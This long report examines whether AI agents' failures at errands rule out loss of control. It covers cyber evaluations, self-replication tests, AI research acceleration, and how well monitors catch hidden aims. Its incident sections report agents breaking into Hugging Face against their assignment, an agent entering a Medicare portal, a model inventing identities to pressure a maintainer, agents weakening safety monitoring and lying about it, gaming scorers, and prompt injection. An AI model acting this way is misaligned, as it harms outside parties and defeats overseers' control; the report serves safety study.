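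The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability in two ways. Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time. The model has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks where the model has to chain many steps together, as a real attacker would. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

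In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025. The February finding was therefore out of date within about two months, at least for weakly defended networks. AISI acknowledged that its ranges, including The Last Ones, had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

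AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses, so a model has to find unintended ones. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing as recently as June, never succeeded. A developer that tested its models every six months could have seen the success rate rise from zero to nearly 100% between two consecutive tests.

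AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so someone using the public versions would have a harder time. Stronger security controls also differ from a security team that spots an intruder and responds. Still, the result suggests that an agent doesn't have to master errands before it can manage an attack. Hacking may suit agents better because, as in programming, they can quickly see whether a step has worked.

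OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a target, its source code, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents. Human experts supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. The model found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a web browser and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. The browser turned out to lack some of the protections in the version people use, so this attack is weaker evidence than it first appeared. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the security company's tests, the model also found and exploited new flaws in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

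On September 3, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, the classification covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A stricter standard than OpenAI's would require repeated success against a network whose defenders are watching for intruders and trying to remove them.

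Safeguards on the leading models may also delay attackers by only a few months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to five months behind closed models on AISI's separate cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. They were further behind on cyber ranges. If the gap on ranges is, say, eight months, attackers could have an unrestricted equivalent of GPT-6 Astra by May 2027. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC is already urging organisations to prepare.

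Testing has become risky. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after an incident it reported in August, and by October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests as they run. AISI had given agents internet access to mirror the tools real attackers have, so the tighter controls could make future scores underestimate what agents can do outside the tests.

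### Surviving without a developer

A developer can normally stop a misbehaving agent by cutting off its access to the model. This wouldn't work if the agent had a copy of the model running somewhere else. To run its own copy, the agent would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), computers powerful enough to run them, money to pay for the computers, and a way to restart when somebody shut it down.

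AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested these requirements separately, with 65 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups, or in nine when only the hardest tasks in each group were counted. Ten tries is a generous allowance, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time will get at least one success in ten about half the time, if the tries are independent. The models could start up rented machines and copy weights out of simple set-ups, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to install copies that would keep running.

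By the end of 2025, AISI had reported success rates above 60% for two leading models on tests of this kind, though it considered real-world success unlikely. The most informative results since then concern parts of the problem. Zero Energy shows that agents can now break into systems, which an agent would need to do to reach its own weights if the developer had restricted access to them. Those weights are presumably better protected than the machines in that range, but AI companies have to defend them against an agent that already works inside the company.

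Earning money looks easier for agents than it did in 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a professional on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Suppose the computing power to run the model costs $200 a day and each freelance job pays $200 (both figures are invented). If clients paid for the same share of its work, the agent would have to attempt two or three jobs a day to break even.

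But identity checks at freelance sites, banks and cloud providers are still an obstacle, just as login codes and payment approvals are for an agent booking a family holiday. An escaped agent could manage without a bank account by breaking into other people's computers and using them, so the cyber results are relevant here too.

A convincing test of the whole ability would start an agent with no accounts or money in a closed copy of the internet and let it run for a month on what it earned there, while testers shut it down every few days. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in May 2024, included a threshold close to this, for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped that threshold from the next version in February 2025.

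### Doing AI research with little human help

An agent that does AI research poses an indirect danger. It could make AI improve so quickly that new abilities, including the other four here, arrive before developers and governments have prepared for them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most precise definition of the threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has at least doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial reason. The doubling is measured against both the speed the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained speed before AI contributed much to research.

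In the policy's example, doubling the speed of progress would require algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual if computing power kept growing at its normal rate. The example assumes that a developer triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which is normally three years of progress (3 × 3 × 3).

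The best outside evidence comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, held around 15 interviews and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

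The public part of the evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed look more impressive.

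METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress on algorithms, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and even responsible if the concern is that AI is advancing too fast. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment about whether a private company has crossed a danger threshold.

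METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It rules out faster growth in computing power as the cause, although it thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. Agents do not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now run far more of them.

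In the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She had no part in her METR colleagues' assessment. Whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained progress. A faster baseline would bring the ratio below two. But the policy requires only that automation is a plausible cause, and METR's estimate easily meets that requirement.

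In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. Anthropic's next report, in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave this estimate with less confidence, and one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

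Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must work to triple progress on algorithms. If progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, growing with the square root of each, a company with the same computing power needs nine times the labour. Cotra suggests about ten times, to allow for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

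Both results are uncertain, so their agreement is limited evidence. Staff answered the poll with emoji on Slack, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. The calculation depends on giving labour and computing power equal weight, with an exponent of 0.5 each. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7, the researchers need to be only about five times as fast, but if it matters less, with an exponent of 0.3, they need to be almost 40 times as fast.

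Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers work under human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check that division too, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

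The 26% alone can't explain a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the work without any human time, the same staff could get through only about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). Much of the speed-up must therefore come from AI helping with the other 74%, which people still lead.

### Pursuing an aim for weeks without anyone noticing

Suppose training gives an agent an aim that its developer didn't intend. If the agent pursues that aim openly, the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. An agent that could hide what it was doing would be far more dangerous, especially inside an AI company. There it might influence how the company trains the next model, or tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge whether that model is safe. Anthropic's policy treats this as the most likely near-term version of the threat.

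Limited long-term memory is one thing that currently makes it harder for an agent to carry out a secret plan over a long job. The full record of the job doesn't fit in the context window, so the agent would have to write the plan down or work it out again each time, and its overseers can read anything it writes down. Better memory would make agents more useful for honest work, but it would also remove this protection if an agent could carry a plan in a form that people can't read.

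METR tests whether agents can hide a second aim by giving them an ordinary software task and a different task to pursue at the same time. A second model monitors the agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. In early results published in January, METR reported that the monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. This is a problem for AI companies because they usually have no stronger model to monitor their newest one.

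A monitor doesn't have to be very good to catch an agent carrying out a long secret project. If the project takes 50 suspicious actions and the monitor catches 5% of them, the agent gets through unnoticed about 8% of the time. With 200 suspicious actions, it gets through less than once in 20,000 tries. This assumes the monitor has an independent chance of catching each action. If the monitor has a blind spot, an agent that finds it can act there repeatedly without being caught. Sensitive monitors also raise false alarms. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day, a monitor that flags 1% of them produces 100 false alarms a day that someone has to review.

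Real monitoring systems have blind spots. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that watches OpenAI's internal agents, as it stood on or before July 21, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. Having people search for weaknesses with the company's consent is a demanding test, and current agents might not have found the same ones.

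Anthropic's threshold for this ability is low. An AI system reaches it if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. In a 2025 report, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Those models had time horizons of at most a couple of hours, so the argument could rely on what they couldn't do. Under the policy, developers are expected to need other evidence as models improve, such as monitoring and tests for a tendency to deceive.

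A stronger demonstration would be an agent that finished a hidden project lasting weeks, under the monitoring companies actually use, and escaped detection most of the time. This is much harder than hiding a second task in a few hours of software work, because the agent has to avoid suspicion every day and a single mistake can expose it.

### Guiding an unskilled person through a long dangerous project

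The last ability is guiding an untrained person through building a biological or chemical weapon, which doesn't require the agent to have a robot or a bank account, or to escape. The person asks the agent what to do, does it, describes what happened and asks again. Like a supervisor, the agent has to remember the state of the project over weeks, notice when something has gone wrong, and adapt its advice to equipment it can't see.

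Knowledge is no longer the main obstacle, since models answer expert-level questions in biology well. Physical skill and materials are still obstacles, and models' tendency to ask too few questions probably is too. In Visa's test, models often failed to find out what a shopper needed from a new television. A novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter, so an adviser who doesn't ask about them will confidently solve the wrong problem.

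In the most direct test, conducted in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless laboratory tasks chosen to resemble the stages of a more dangerous project. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

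The trial offers limited reassurance about the models of mid-2025. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models are also more than a year out of date. A trial like this takes months to run and analyse, so people are usually using newer models by the time the results appear.

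Developers have acted before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution in May 2025. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching "High" capability in biology, and began treating a model as High the following month. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could complete a weapon with its model's help.

A trial in which novices with AI finished the whole project several times as often as novices without it would be a clear sign of crossing the line. Anthropic's policy sets a further threshold for models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists on a well-funded team trying to develop something new. This threshold is harder to test because running the project would be unethical and there are too few such specialists for a large comparison.

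### Which thresholds have developers reached?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous abilities and what the company will do when a model acquires them. The thresholds in these frameworks only partly overlap.

| Ability | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber intrusion | No threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided | Gives attackers enough help to cause severe additional harm |
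| Surviving alone | No separate threshold | Under study, no threshold | No separate threshold |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the speed of progress | Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates any AI research team |
| Hidden aims | Could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage | Under study, no threshold | Exploratory: could undermine human control |
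| Helping novices build weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Gives actors with modest resources enough help to cause severe additional harm |

OpenAI reports that its models have reached its Critical threshold for cyber and its High threshold for biology. Its agents often fail at research tasks lasting a few hours, so its top threshold for AI research still looks some way off. Anthropic applies the protections for its first weapons threshold and says its models may soon reach its AI research threshold. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's thresholds, though it had triggered an early warning for cyber.

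These reports can't be compared directly. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's policy does, so GPT-6 Astra made news by crossing it. Each company also judges its own models, and METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that a company and an outside evaluator can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even when they look at the same data.

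Crossing a threshold doesn't commit a company to stopping, either. OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra and then released it with safeguards. Anthropic used to promise that it would protect its own models well enough to keep their risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February, its policy has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. For automated AI research, those measures include security strong enough to stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model.

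## What do the incidents of 2026 show about agents that still fail at errands?

In July 2026, AI agents got stuck on an OpenAI test, so they looked for a way to cheat and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and at least some of those 198 are impossible.

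OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure what its models could do at their best. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that its products have, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal prototype that the company never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

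| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | In training, an agent with a blocked spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| May 26 | Other agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices around this time |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents using an improvised message board, but they let the test go on |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload an internal server, and OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
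| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and get back online |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects the agents on its own network, makes the connection and discloses it |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had too many transcripts to read and left much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", so the counts are approximate.

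The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems and reported it to the police before anyone knew the source. OpenAI ended the test after its July 19 alert and had stopped all work with the prototype by July 25.

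The attack on Hugging Face gained the agents nothing. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, within four hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the paper that introduced the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents had spent several days on a skilled intrusion because they guessed wrong about how they would be scored, and agents fail at errands through the same kind of mistake.

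### A health question and a software project

Another OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website on June 18. While researching the cost of public healthcare, it reached non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) confirms that this was a health research task, which makes it closer to an ordinary errand than the Hugging Face attack was. The agent used a research model, so it may have lacked the safeguards of a released product.

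OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. That claim was still under investigation when Novaknown published *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

Nobody seems to have stopped this agent at the time. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test runs, and told the government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the agent had reached four government systems. The agency that received the email read it the next day and took another four days to alert Australia's cyber agency. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour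 by its agents, most of them from May or June.

In a cyber test from July 25 to 28, the UK's AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 122 attempts at two challenges, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

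In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it, according to Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and investigated, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

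At first AISI couldn't tell whether the model had understood that its targets were real. In October it reported that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Confusion better explains four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. In those incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet.

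### When people gave the orders

No person told any of these agents to attack a real target. By contrast, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. Claude's safeguards were on, but the attackers got around them by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 and closed the accounts.

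On that estimate, the same team could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its work.

### Why intrusion can be easier than an errand

Even the best agents on ShellBench fail more than a third of its everyday tasks. Agents could still break into a well-run company partly because they had so many attempts, which is the explanation with the best evidence. Thousands of agents could try different routes, and one agent's discovery became available to all the others on the message board.

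Suppose an intrusion needs five separate discoveries and each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making all five. If 1,200 agents search and share their results, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1,200), and the chance of getting all five is about 17%. Most of the agents ran on the same model and would often have failed in the same way, so sharing helped less than this calculation implies. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached separately. A family booking a holiday can't use 1,200 agents, so it doesn't get this advantage.

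Persistence also mattered. Of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had ever solved, so a task in that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join in. An agent given an impossible errand might give up or invent an answer, but these agents had the time and tools to look for another way.

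Quick feedback probably helped too, as it does in software repair. An agent can tell right away whether a stolen password works, and agents at OpenAI tested credentials before passing them on. Nobody has rerun the Hugging Face incident without this feedback, so we can only infer that it made the difference there.

The claim that failures matter less in an intrusion than in an errand is also partly an inference. OpenAI reports that many of the agents' other attacks failed, and these failures evidently didn't stop the successful one. But the failures had little consequence for the agents partly because OpenAI's staff had not acted on the early warnings.

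Errands depend more than ExploitGym's tasks on wishes the user hasn't stated. Agents often failed to uncover such wishes in Visa's test, whereas ExploitGym gives them a written goal. This difference fits the pattern, but no experiment described here has tested one model on matched errands and intrusions that differ only in how clearly the goal is stated.

Finally, these agents ignored the limits of their assignment. An agent booking a flight is supposed to stop at a login page if it has no password, but many of the agents at OpenAI noted that attacking outside companies was beyond their assignment and carried on. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems, but kept using its access. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that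 none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI.

### Misaligned goals or neglected security?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face attack. In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points to three conditions: the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel is most worried about the goal. It thinks current training can lead agents to adopt aims of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one could happen.

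In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel has blamed the model for its developer's conduct. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. They would hold the company legally liable, which doesn't require settling how likely a catastrophe is. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions.

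Plenty of evidence points to poor security. An internal team saw agents breaking the rules in late May, and OpenAI had further chances to stop them on June 27 and July 5. Many of the agents shared the same credentials for an internal server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The UN panel itself calls neglect of basic security the immediate lesson, so the two sides disagree less about what went wrong than about what matters most.

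Weak security doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, though. Security may also become a weaker defence as models improve, since these agents found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned and its safeguards were inadequate. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring and attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

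The report's own examples make "rare" hard to accept. The agent that tried to reach the internet on May 8 only had to complete a spreadsheet, but it needed online files that it couldn't open. Another agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of rule-breaking increased during one of the training runs behind the prototype. The full combination of July may have been rare, but broken tasks and incentives to work around them are common in training on this scale.

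These examples also make the competing interpretations easier to reconcile. If training rewards agents for breaking out of their limits, they will probably learn to do it, and the developer is responsible for the rewards. What the agents did to the computers is enough to show the problem, whether or not their stated reasoning can be trusted.

OpenAI has some evidence that its products are safer than the test set-up. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had the harness and standing instructions that customers use. But a 100-fold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and a single discovery can be enough if others can use it.

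### Harm from too little ability

Other agents do damage because they are bad at their jobs. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the agent that ran out of disk space made a similar mistake when it deleted the only copy of an experiment. Neither agent had to trick anyone to do this, because their users had already given them access.

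Agents capable enough to read a user's email can also fail to recognise whose instructions they should follow, and obey ones that someone has planted in a web page or an email. This weakness is known as prompt injection. In August 2025, the browser company Brave showed that text on a web page could lead Perplexity's Comet to hand over what an attacker needed to enter the user's account.

Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but people will also give them more work. If a new agent makes serious mistakes half as often and its users give it ten times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes rises fivefold. More capable agents may still be easy to manipulate. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, and another replied "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate one another into unintended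 behaviour.

In some incidents, it is unclear whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or understood them and went ahead anyway. A user would need to know which it was to prevent a repeat. In October, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

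Agents' incompetence also sometimes protects people. The agents at OpenAI got in each other's way, and their heavy traffic crashed the server they were using, which set off an alarm. Mythos 5 failed to persuade one careful maintainer with the identities it had invented.

### The premise that fails

The incidents show that a system can often fail at simple chains of action and still succeed at harder ones, contrary to the third premise of the inability argument. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack has no published score on errands. But GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced part of the attack, and GPT-6 Astra, a later model, breaks into AISI's hardest test network while still failing more than a third of ShellBench. An agent's failures at errands therefore give little assurance about what it could do to a computer network.

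The second premise, that agents often fail at errands, is still true. The first, that a serious loss of control would take long plans, recovery from setbacks, and money, accounts and computers, needs to be only partly revised. The agents at OpenAI kept going for days after setbacks, and they used other people's accounts instead of opening their own, so they did not need money or have to pass an identity check. But the prototype still ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could shut it down once it understood what was happening. For a time, OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents, which meets part of the UN panel's definition of loss of control, but the agents had not become impossible to stop.

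The argument's conclusion that current systems can't cause a serious loss of control may therefore still be true, but it no longer follows from their failures at errands. It now depends on whether agents can keep running and stay hidden while a developer tries to remove them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra expects that leading agents will probably be able to maintain a secret foothold inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

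Her forecast extrapolates from one incident in which, she says, the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. They faked some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The faked commands were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer, so they show little about how well the agents could hide from people looking for them.
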